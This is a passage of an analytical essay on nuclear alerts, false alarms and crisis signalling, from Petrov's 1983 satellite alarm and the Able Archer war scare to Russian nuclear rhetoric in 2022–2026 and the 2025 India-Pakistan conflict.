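In *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, Sagan (1985) attributed the accidents more to the size of the organisations involved than to careless individuals. He argued that leaders who order an alert do not fully control what follows. A president chooses the alert level, but thousands of people then carry out plans that others wrote years earlier, most of which no president sees. Commanders fill in the details according to their own training and interests. Other activities, such as a scheduled missile test, go ahead because nobody thinks to cancel them.

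The United States went to DEFCON 3 on 11 September 2001, a decade after the Cold War ended. Blair told Smithsonian that officials chose that level because it was the quickest way to tighten security around military bases, although they knew it did not really suit an attack by terrorists in airliners. The same order put nuclear bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert.

An alert can also change how warning officers judge evidence. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in a supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe American procedures from about 1975, drawing partly on Blair's research. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, gave equal weight to satellites, ground radar and intelligence about the political situation. Two of these were enough for a high-confidence report of an attack. In a severe crisis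 the political intelligence already pointed to war, so a single false alarm from a satellite or radar could be enough to produce such a report. NORAD also worried about sabotage, and in a crisis it might treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Schelling had expected frightened governments to demand less evidence before responding, and under these procedures a crisis reduced the evidence needed from sensors without anyone having to decide to reduce it.

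None of the three alerts showed what happens when both superpowers go on high alert at the same time. That would have been a harder test, because each side's warning officers would have been watching the other's bombers take off.

The obvious objection to Sagan is that no bomb exploded by accident and no crew launched without orders. Hudson Institute's *Decision Time* discusses what Sagan calls the "catch 22 of close calls": the same near miss can be evidence that the safeguards work or that disaster was close. At Kincheloe the safeguards worked, because the command post recalled the crews as it was meant to. The rescue at Volk Field was lucky, because it depended on an officer who happened to drive to the runway in time.

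Sagan later applied the same reasoning to countries with new nuclear arsenals. In *More Will Be Worse*, he supported sharing technology that makes weapons safer and more secure without making them quicker to use. But he warned that even this help could backfire if it persuaded those governments they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert.

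## The Soviet false alarm and war scare of 1983

American leaders meant the alerts of 1962, 1969 and 1973 as signals. In the autumn of 1983 Washington was not trying to frighten Moscow with a nuclear alert, but Soviet officers were watching for a first strike and twice received reports that could indicate one. In September a satellite system reported missiles flying from Montana. In November a NATO exercise produced several of the signs of war that Soviet intelligence had told its officers to look for.

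Relations were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. NATO was also about to put American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that Soviet planners calculated these missiles would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missile's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

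### Five missiles from Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow. His centre checked warnings from the new Oko satellites before passing them to the main early-warning command. Soviet border radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, when perhaps 15 minutes remained. The satellites could detect the heat of its engines at launch, which doubled the warning to about 30 minutes. The extra time was important for a doctrine of launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack and before it lands. A report published by the National Security Archive (2025) shows that CIA analysts believed the Soviet Union had such a doctrine.

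The system reported one launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a probable explanation. The satellite on watch was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight before it reached the infrared sensors. But it was close to the autumn equinox, and the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were lined up. High clouds over the base had little air above them to absorb the light, so they could have reflected sunlight that looked as bright to the sensors as a missile's exhaust. The system would have added launches as different clouds caught the sun.

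Forden and his co-authors call the cloud explanation a guess. A later investigation also blamed sunlight reflecting off cloud tops, according to press reports quoted by the National Security Archive. The year after the alarm, the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, which would make sense if a reflection had caused the alarm.

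Petrov had been taught to expect a massive attack, and he decided that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which were more reliable, showed nothing unusual. But real missiles would not have appeared on the radars for about another quarter of an hour, so the screens would have been empty in the first minutes of a real attack too. The historian Simon Miles reports in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Petrov dismissed the alarm immediately. If so, he relied on the number of missiles and his distrust of the satellites, and the radars could only confirm his decision afterwards.

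The General Staff in Moscow knew about the alarm, although in the popular version Petrov saved the world by keeping it to himself. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, for example, says he breached protocol by not informing his superiors. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's own account suggests that its officers were calling him for more information. Miles writes that they accepted his judgement straight away.

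Petrov also could not have launched any missiles himself. The Advisory Board concluded that probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The missiles also needed unlocking codes that only the top leadership could release. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, other people would still have had to believe him and decide what to do. They might have had ten minutes, and the general secretary, Yuri Andropov, was suffering from kidney failure. Nobody knows what they would have done. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then questioned him repeatedly and reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat so that they would not have to admit that the satellite system had gone into service too early.

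Miles takes the General Staff's calm as evidence that it did not seriously expect an attack, since frightened officers would have challenged such a quick dismissal. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that if this account is right, the incident is more informative about crisis stability than the NATO exercise in November. Soviet officers had an actual report of incoming missiles and seem to have discounted it because they thought an attack politically unlikely. September 1983 was tense, but the two sides were not in a confrontation like the one over Cuba. In such a confrontation, the same report would have reached people who already thought an attack quite likely.

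### RYAN and its indicators

The Soviet intelligence services had been watching for a surprise attack since 1981. In May of that year Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of KGB officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. The senior Soviet commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941. The KGB named its programme to prevent another RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

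A government about to start a nuclear war would have to prepare for it, and some of the preparations would be visible, so the KGB drew up lists of signs to watch for. Miles describes one from 1984, which covered political and military activity, intelligence work, civil defence and the economy. Officers were to look for unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock, museums moving exhibits to safety and large transfers of money to Switzerland. Other instructions required reports on the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

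In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent a standing order to its residencies (stations inside Soviet embassies) in NATO countries. They were to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. The order described nuclear consultations among the NATO allies as probably one of the stages of immediate preparation for an attack. It put the time between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the strike at seven to ten days.

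RYAN also had a computer model, which estimated whether the United States was becoming strong enough to be tempted to attack. According to the Advisory Board, which gives the fullest description, the KGB developed the model in the 1970s and told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer model. The model held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 people kept it up to date.

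The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 percent but preferred a safety margin, at 70 percent. By 1984 the figure was 45 percent. If it fell below 40 percent, the KGB and the military leadership were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a passage whose source is still secret, a pre-emptive attack would have followed within weeks, but the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had any plan tied to the number.

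At best, the score measured how tempting an attack would look to the United States. The KGB fed in figures on the Soviet budget, labour force and currency reserves, so a few bad years for the Soviet economy could lower the score even if American intentions hadn't changed. Nobody could check the thresholds against experience either, because there had never been a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons and used them.

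### How looking for signs produced them

The KGB's political officers in London did not believe an attack was near. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They suspected that their own residency, the KGB's London station, was partly to blame because it had been sending alarming reports to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that residencies had to report alarming information even when they doubted it.

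Moscow had asked, among other things, for evidence of blood drives, and an officer sent in a story about a local campaign for blood donors. In March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting, which must have encouraged similar ones. That month the London chief ordered a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common to be cabled to Moscow as a matter "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report.

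Officers usually left out the source and the context, so an analyst in Moscow could not easily tell whether a report came from secret intelligence or a newspaper, and could not tell whether the blood drive was unusual. The drive would have been evidence of war only if such campaigns were more common before wars than at other times. The Advisory Board called the result a self-reinforcing cycle, in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. But these London examples date from 1984, so they are better evidence of how the cycle worked than of what Soviet leaders believed in November 1983.

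American counter-intelligence may have made matters worse. The FBI noted that some double agents had passed the Soviets material on military programmes that could suggest a plan to strike first.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was NATO's yearly rehearsal of its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, a command-post exercise in which headquarters staffs mostly exchange messages and few forces move. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November. Some accounts say it began on 2 November, but a letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) disputes this, citing a US Air Force report from the time. In the scenario, Soviet troops had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replied with limited nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe and, when those failed, with an all-out attack.

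Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, list features that an observer could have mistaken for real preparation. Some of them were new that year:

- NATO used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and British intelligence reported that the message formats had also changed substantially.
- In earlier years the exercise had begun with forces already at General Alert. In 1983 messages moved them there on paper, from normal readiness through each stage.
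- Commanders shifted from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones and consulted cells in Washington and London.
- Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.
- In the larger series of exercises to which Able Archer belonged, 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

The consultations were perhaps the most awkward feature, because the KGB's February order had instructed officers to treat them as a likely stage of preparation for an attack. But the White House kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise so that it would clearly be a rehearsal.

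Soviet forces reacted with more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than in earlier years. From 4 to 10 November they suspended all other flying, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them, and some forces went to 30-minute readiness around the clock, with priority targets assigned. Most of the known activity involved air forces in East Germany and Poland, but Miles reports that some missile bases also raised their alert level and practised launches.

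Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, saw signs of this and advised against raising American forces' alert level in response. The Advisory Board thought he had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told officers in Europe that Moscow might fear an attack. Perroots later asked what might have happened if American forces had begun their own precautionary alert. Two CIA officials who answered him in 1989 called his concerns legitimate up to a point. They wrote that another officer might have recommended such an alert, and that it "could have serious escalatory consequences".

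### How dangerous it was

American analysts at first thought the Soviets were mostly making propaganda against the new missiles. A May 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. It noted that Moscow had raised the readiness of only selected air units, which would have been a strange way to prepare for nuclear war.

In June 1984 the CIA director, William Casey, sent Reagan a different view. The Soviets had stopped lending army trucks and men for the harvest, converted tractor plants to make tanks and kept conscripts in service longer, and Casey thought these measures were too expensive to be just for show. Threats are more believable for the same reason when they require a sacrifice. Casey's evidence supports a long-term Soviet fear of war, but it has little bearing on one week in November 1983.

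The Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1989, using secret files and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found it hard to judge how much. Its best argument was that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the preparations hidden from American intelligence, which would make no sense if they were only a show of force. The Board thought that some Soviet units were preparing either to pre-empt a NATO attack or to respond to one. It also noticed that the earlier analysts had assumed that any unit they knew nothing about was at normal readiness.

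The Board asked analysts to set out each plausible explanation and estimate both how likely it was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly, rather than look for one confident answer. In 1984 propaganda might reasonably have seemed the most likely explanation, but dismissing a real fear of attack would have been much more dangerous than mistaking propaganda for real fear.

Jones and colleagues, who helped get the review declassified in 2015, call it the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real. In a 1997 study published by the CIA, Benjamin Fischer also judged that Soviet fears were more genuine than invented.

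Miles searched the archives of Moscow's former allies and found very little alarm. An East German briefing shows detailed knowledge of the script before the exercise began, and notes that the nuclear escalation served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. The Czechoslovak report on Able Archer is barely more than a page long. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet officers were also listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

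The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the Politburo had never discussed the exercise. Sergei Akhromeev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, denied that there had been a general alert, and other officers said much the same.

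Miles also challenges Gordievsky, the main witness for the view that war was close. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it. Miles describes RYAN as a research project that could not have driven anyone to war. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate, told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about RYAN were still to be made, and the KGB did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986. This is hard to reconcile with the Advisory Board's account of a model whose scores were already going to the Politburo every month. The Board may be describing an older index of national power, and Miles an unfinished programme for processing indicators.

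The American evidence is good on what Soviet units did, but much weaker on why they did it. Torigian treats the episode as a warning against reconstructing another government's thinking from American files alone. Miles's evidence comes closer to the leaders but has its own gaps. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and retired generals have reasons to remember being calm. East German officials did not necessarily know what the Soviet General Staff thought, and the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* reports that most of the East German papers on RYAN do not discuss Able Archer. Miles gives much weight to the Soviet alert ending on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, but the Board's account has it ending by the 11th.

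Some Soviet evidence also supports the Board's view. In February 1984 a confidential article in the General Staff's journal said that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell apart from preparations for a large attack. The author may have believed this, or may have been arguing for a larger budget. Access to the documents is not improving. The National Security Archive reports that the State Department has deleted 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memorandum, from its published history.

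The two sides of the debate are partly talking about different people. Soviet air commanders in Central Europe could take serious precautions against an attack that the Politburo never discussed. There is good evidence that some Soviet nuclear units were unusually ready and that their opponents did not understand why, but little evidence that Soviet leaders nearly ordered a first strike. The units' readiness would have been dangerous if NATO had responded with an alert of its own, because Soviet officers would then have seen real preparations as well as rehearsed ones.

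The scare may have mattered most for its effect on Reagan. A week after the exercise he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended one. Such a message would be an assurance in Schelling's sense. Torigian argues that Reagan's belief in the scare helped push him towards a steadier relationship with Moscow. But Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending, and meant to ignore them in either case.

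### Indicators and machine learning

The Board and Miles disagree about whether RYAN frightened anyone important, but on either account its reports were poor evidence of a coming attack. When an agency orders its officers to find signs of attack and praises them for doing so, some of their reports will result from the order itself. Even a large number of such reports should therefore not be counted as independent observations. Whoever assesses them needs to know how they were gathered and be able to compare them with evidence from elsewhere, such as Rupp's from inside NATO.

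The Advisory Board suspected that Soviet leaders were inclined to believe the computer model because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and the model reduced a confusing question to a number. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Miles, however, found more skepticism than trust. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, considered RYAN a waste of time, and a senior party official in Moscow pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks.

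The KGB model is only partly comparable to a machine-learning system. Specialists apparently chose its elements and weights themselves, whereas a machine-learning system estimates its weights from examples. Given years of ordinary records, such a system could learn how often blood drives and full car parks occur in peacetime, which would correct one of RYAN's worst faults. But it could not learn from records what precedes a nuclear surprise attack, because no nuclear power has ever launched one against another. Its designers would have to supply that part from exercises, simulations or older wars, much as the KGB did. Better software would also not have stopped officers from selecting their reports to please Moscow.

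Petrov's alarm had a different cause. The satellite detected real sunlight, which looked like a launch because of an alignment its designers had not foreseen. Petrov rightly doubted the alarm, partly because the system was new and he thought it unreliable. A better system would raise fewer false alarms, but an officer who had long found it reliable would have less reason to doubt the next one.

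## Nuclear signals in the Ukraine war and the 2025 India-Pakistan conflict

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most nuclear signals have been speeches, articles and interviews, and few have involved the weapons themselves. Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government, counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between the invasion and 17 December 2024. Perkovich (2026), a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, concludes in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* that only one of them materially changed the risk of nuclear war.

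### Sorting words from preparations

Perkovich sorts frightening signals into four kinds. In an allusion, a state reminds people that it has nuclear weapons without threatening to use them soon. President Vladimir Putin did this on 8 February 2022, when he said at a press conference with French President Emmanuel Macron that Russia was one of the world's leading nuclear powers. A gesture is an act involving nuclear forces that a state wants others to notice. On 19 February, for example, Putin and Belarusian leader Aleksandr Lukashenko attended an exercise of Russia's strategic forces, which Russian cameras filmed from many angles for European audiences.

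A preparation is a step towards using nuclear weapons. An expressed threat is an official statement, backed by gestures or preparations, that a state may soon use nuclear weapons unless its adversary gives way. The American alerts of 1969 and 1973 were gestures by these definitions.

Perkovich's main test is whether the operational status of the forces changed. Even a real change can be hard to interpret, because a state may raise its alert level to prepare to launch, to frighten its rival or to protect its missiles from attack. In March 1969, during border clashes with China, Soviet leaders put their rocket forces in the Far East on higher alert for several days. That September, a Soviet writer with KGB connections wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet weapons were aimed at China's nuclear sites, but that Moscow showed no noticeable preparations for war. A later study by Michael Gerson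 found no evidence that Soviet leaders had seriously considered a strike.

### The order of February 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days into the invasion, Putin ordered his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, to put Russia's deterrent forces on a "special regime of combat duty". He gave the order on television, and complained of Western sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO countries. The phrase matched no alert level known to outside analysts. Shoigu reported the next day that the command posts of the missile forces, the Northern and Pacific fleets and the long-range bombers had begun working with extra staff. American officials said they saw no noticeable change in the forces themselves.

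The extra staff might have helped Russia to pass on a launch order, or Shoigu may have chosen the smallest step that would satisfy Putin's vague instruction. Many Russian missiles can be launched within minutes on an ordinary day, so the instruction could do little to make them more ready. Perkovich classes the instruction as an allusion accompanied by a gesture.

Washington did not change its own alert level. It also postponed a test of a Minuteman III, its land-based long-range missile, then cancelled it in April. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force had gone ahead with a scheduled test. Russia was less cautious and tested its new Sarmat missile on 20 April, though it notified Washington in advance.

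The Biden administration was equally careful with words. According to Perkovich, senior officials never used the stock phrase "all options are on the table", and they called Russia's nuclear allusions irresponsible. When the press reported a new threat, Western officials usually said they had detected no preparations to use nuclear weapons. President Trump departed from this approach in August 2025 by announcing that he had moved two submarines in response to remarks by the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev.

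France answered Russia's nuclear signals with its own. As the invasion began, the French foreign minister said Putin should understand that NATO was a nuclear alliance too. In March 2022, Macron sent two more missile submarines to join the one already on patrol, putting three of France's four at sea at once for the first time. He did not announce the move, but he meant Russian officials to detect it.

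### September and October 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops routed Russian forces in the Kharkiv region and pressed them around Kherson, in the south. Putin said on 21 September that if anyone threatened Russia's territorial integrity, "we will certainly make use of all weapon systems available to us". He added that he was not bluffing. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including land that Ukraine was about to retake.

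American intelligence then told President Biden that there was up to a 50 per cent chance of Russia using nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its hold on Crimea was in doubt. The figure comes from Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), which Perkovich cites. It applied only if the Russian army collapsed, so it was not the overall chance of nuclear war that autumn. The army did not collapse, and Russia withdrew from Kherson in November with most of its troops.

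The estimate drew on Putin's statement, the military situation and intercepted Russian military communications. American newspapers reported that November that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a short-range nuclear weapon, and that Putin had not taken part. Perkovich was told only that the assessment rested on "exquisite intelligence", meaning very sensitive sources, though he heard vague suggestions that it included activity that might have been preparation of short-range weapons. The officers may have been planning for a contingency, and they may also have suspected that the Americans were listening. The public evidence therefore shows that American officials were frightened, but not how close Russia came to using a nuclear weapon.

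American officials sent their warnings privately. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said on 25 September that Washington had told Moscow, at very high levels, that using nuclear weapons would have "catastrophic consequences", but he did not say publicly what they would be. In Woodward's account, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told Shoigu by telephone in October that if Russia used a nuclear weapon of any size, the United States would reconsider all the limits it had observed in Ukraine. Austin's threat also implied an assurance that the limits would stay if Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The CIA director, William Burns, met his Russian counterpart, Sergei Naryshkin, in Ankara on 14 November to repeat the warning about consequences.

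On 27 October Putin said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons and had only hinted at them in reply to Western statements. American warnings may have contributed to this, and so may the prospect of international condemnation, which Putin and other officials mentioned several times. Or he may never have intended to use the weapons.

Perkovich proposes nine yes-or-no questions for judging a signal, four about words and five about physical activity. More yes answers indicate a more serious signal. He judged the September and October episode urgent, but not the February one. The answers given here to the individual questions are interpretations of the public evidence.

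| Question | February 2022 | September and October 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did a leader who can order a launch make the statement? | Yes | Yes |
| Did he make a clear demand? | No | Partly: leave what Russia calls its territory alone |
| Did Russia's losses meet its criteria for nuclear use? | No | Not yet, but a collapse might have |
| Did Russia need to act at once? | No | Perhaps, if its lines broke |
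| Was the activity secret? | No | Yes |
| Was it very hard to detect? | No | Apparently |
| Was it rare? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it involve nuclear weapons? | No sign of it | Possibly |
| Did it look more like attack than protection? | No | Not publicly known |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake. The French submarine deployment was unannounced, unprecedented and involved nuclear weapons, yet Perkovich considers it only a gesture. Nobody had attacked France, French officials had made no threats, and Macron was trying to mediate with Putin. A Russian analyst who knew only about the submarines could reasonably have been more worried.

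### Whether Russia deterred the West

Some commentators think Russia was bluffing throughout, and that Western governments let fear of nuclear war stop them from helping Ukraine win. They have some evidence. In April 2022 the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, cited the risk of nuclear war when he refused to send tanks, but Germany agreed to send them the following January. The United States hesitated for a long time over longer-range missiles, then supplied them and eventually let Ukraine fire them into Russia. Ukraine also recaptured the city of Kherson after Putin declared it Russian, and he did not use "all weapon systems available".

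Defenders of caution reply that slow deliveries may have kept each step tolerable to Moscow, though nobody can test this. The recapture of Kherson shows that Putin would not automatically keep his promise to defend annexed territory, but it is weak evidence about Crimea, which American intelligence considered the more dangerous case.

Russia's signals also affected countries differently. Ukraine was fighting for its existence and behaved as though undeterred (Sood 2026, *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*). The United States and Ukraine's other main supporters ruled out joining the fighting from the start. Fear of nuclear war was probably one of several reasons, so Russia's signals don't fully explain why NATO stayed out. The strongest argument that the signals worked is that they delayed some weapons by months, which mattered a good deal to Ukraine.

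### Russian signals in 2026

Russian officials were still hinting at nuclear use in late 2026. In a law journal article published on 23 November, Medvedev, now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations" in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, as Sanders (2026) reported in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*. Medvedev added that Russia weighs its response against the damage it has suffered. A week earlier, Putin had joined Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought.

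The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the article was meant to make Western governments stop Ukraine's drone and missile strikes on Russia. In its assessment, summarised in *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари дронами* (2026), the institute notes that Medvedev also said Russia had seen no "direct need" for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Russia had widened its published grounds for using nuclear weapons. These grounds now include a conventional attack that threatens its territorial integrity, and reports of a mass launch of missiles or drones across its border.

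Medvedev cannot order a launch, he set no deadline, and he said the weapons weren't needed. His statement is therefore an allusion when judged by Perkovich's questions. It may even have weakened Russian deterrence, because he told Ukraine and its allies that they had already crossed the threshold and nothing had happened.

Counting nuclear threats from headlines can inflate the total. In a speech at the Valdai forum in Moscow on 1 October, Putin said that escalating retaliation "leads to a fatal point of no return", but also that nobody must ever use weapons of mass destruction. The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk* (2026) presented this as a warning. Шульга's Ukrainian-language headline, *Путін припустив, що ядерна зброя буде застосована*, translates as "Putin suggested that nuclear weapons would be used", so someone relying on headlines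 could easily have counted the speech as another threat.

Russia also moved real forces in 2026, mostly in public:

- In May Russian and Belarusian troops practised delivering mock nuclear warheads to Belarusian missile units. Both governments publicised it, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026). Some analysts think the Russian deployment in Belarus is mainly political.
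- In August Russia tested a mobile long-range missile from Plesetsk, days after drones had reportedly targeted the site, as Nilsen (2026), in *Russia flexes its nuclear muscle from Plesetsk*, reported.
- In October mobile launchers for Yars long-range missiles dispersed along patrol routes and changed field positions, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya, Yars kıtalararası balistik füze sistemleriyle tatbikat yapıyor*.
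- Later that month a submarine launched a Bulava missile, and the defence ministry released a video, according to Safronov (2026), in *Russian Submarine Generalissimus Suvorov Launches Bulava Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*.

*Комплексы "Ярс" с ядерными боеголовками вывели на учения. Что будут отрабатывать военные* (2026), an article on the Yars exercise in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, begins with an assurance that the launchers' departure had nothing to do with the war in Ukraine. It says the army holds such exercises regularly to keep the launchers ready.

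The Belarus exercise is harder for observers to interpret. As an example of what real preparation might look like, Perkovich describes Russian troops taking warheads from storage in Belarus, fitting them to Iskander missiles and moving the missiles secretly to launch points. Rehearsing part of this in public makes a real delivery harder to recognise. NATO's Able Archer exercise created a similar problem for Soviet officers in 1983.

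Outsiders can also see slower changes. In November, analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London judged from satellite images that Russia might be preparing to deploy the Sarmat missile despite failed tests, according to Murdoch (2026) in *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures*. Nine months after the New START arms treaty expired, Lemon (2026) reported in *Russia Prioritizing Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure as NATO Tensions Spike* that a deputy defence minister had said building for the nuclear forces was a priority. These changes affect what Russia could do in future years but are poor evidence of what it intends to do next week.

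### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 10 May 2025 Trump announced a ceasefire between India and Pakistan, and soon afterwards he said, "We stopped a nuclear conflict". The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for an independent investigation. On 7 May India attacked nine sites that it said terrorists used. The two countries then exchanged drone, missile and artillery fire, and by the morning of 10 May India was striking Pakistani military airfields.

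Sood, a former Indian diplomat, found that neither country made nuclear threats or used allusions or gestures that raised the prospect of nuclear escalation. On the Pakistani side, Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, found "no nuclear signalling of note". Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022. All three writers have an interest in making their own side look responsible, but they could also have accused the other side of nuclear blackmail, as India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, did in a speech on 12 May. Sood disagrees with Yusuf and Zeb about much else in the conflict, so their agreement on this point is some evidence that they are right.

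Some signs were still ambiguous. The most important was that American officials heard that Pakistan's National Command Authority, which makes decisions about the country's nuclear weapons, was about to meet. Sood notes that Pakistan's defence minister said on 10 May that no meeting had taken place, while Yusuf and Zeb write that the prime minister called one and then cancelled it. Both accounts can be true, since a cancelled meeting would not have taken place. Calling the meeting could have been a gesture, as it was in the crisis of February 2019, when Pakistan's military spokesman announced one and said he hoped people knew what the Authority meant.

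On 24 April, the day after India suspended the treaty for sharing the Indus rivers, a Pakistani committee promised to answer any diversion of Pakistan's water "with full force across the complete spectrum of National Power". This resembles "full spectrum deterrence", Pakistan's name for a doctrine that includes battlefield nuclear weapons. But the statement was about water, and "national power" also covers non-nuclear forces. India maintained that some of the air bases it struck hosted nuclear assets, but American observers and Pakistani sources dispute this. If Pakistani commanders had believed that India was trying to destroy their nuclear weapons, they could have felt pressure to use them, even though nobody had made a nuclear threat.

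Trump's claim also depends on intelligence that nobody has published. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the war "none of our business". Within about a day the United States received what officials called "alarming intelligence", and Vance telephoned Modi. The intelligence may have concerned nuclear forces, or only the next round of air strikes. Pakistan thanked Trump for his intervention, while India insisted that the two countries had arranged the ceasefire themselves. American pressure probably helped end the fighting, but there is no public evidence that a nuclear war was about to start.

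India and Pakistan normally keep their nuclear forces off alert, so either would have to take several steps before it could use them. These steps give outsiders more to look for than they have with Russian or American missiles, which are always ready. Yusuf and Zeb found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun the steps in any of the five crises they studied. Sood reports that India is putting mobile missiles in sealed canisters to shorten deployment, which may leave outsiders with less to look for.

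*Dangerous myth of the nuclear bluff* (2026), a column in the Pakistani newspaper The News, objects that these studies treat the absence of ultimatums as evidence that the danger was overstated. The objection is partly fair, because Perkovich studies what leaders intend to convey and sets accidents aside, and a conventional war can become nuclear without anyone announcing it. But the studies are evidence against the claim that either government was threatening nuclear war.

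The two countries also talk to each other mainly through Washington, which gives each a reason to exaggerate. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state at the time, said Indian officials told him in 2019 that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's army chief told another American official that India had moved first. Pompeo recalled that it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects this account is somewhat exaggerated too.

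### Crying wolf and missing the attack

Perkovich warns against two opposite mistakes. One is for officials and journalists to call every remark a threat, because people stop paying attention when nothing happens. This may already be happening in Europe, where *Krievijas kodolšantāža* (2026), published by the Latvian daily nra.lv, describes the Kremlin's nuclear rhetoric as predictable blackmail that no longer works. The other mistake is to assume that an adversary would not dare to attack, as American commanders did before Pearl Harbor. In 1941 Stalin discounted signs of a German invasion partly because he expected Hitler to issue an ultimatum first. A state that wants concessions has to say so, but a state planning a surprise attack has good reason to keep quiet, so an absence of threats is only mildly reassuring.

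Leaders' statements are also becoming easier to fake. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, warns that an AI-generated video of a leader making a nuclear threat could escalate a crisis. Even without AI, a hoaxer posing as India's foreign minister during the 2008 Mumbai crisis telephoned Pakistan's president with a threat, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. An impersonator with a fake video might answer Perkovich's questions about words convincingly, but could not back up the threat by moving warheads.

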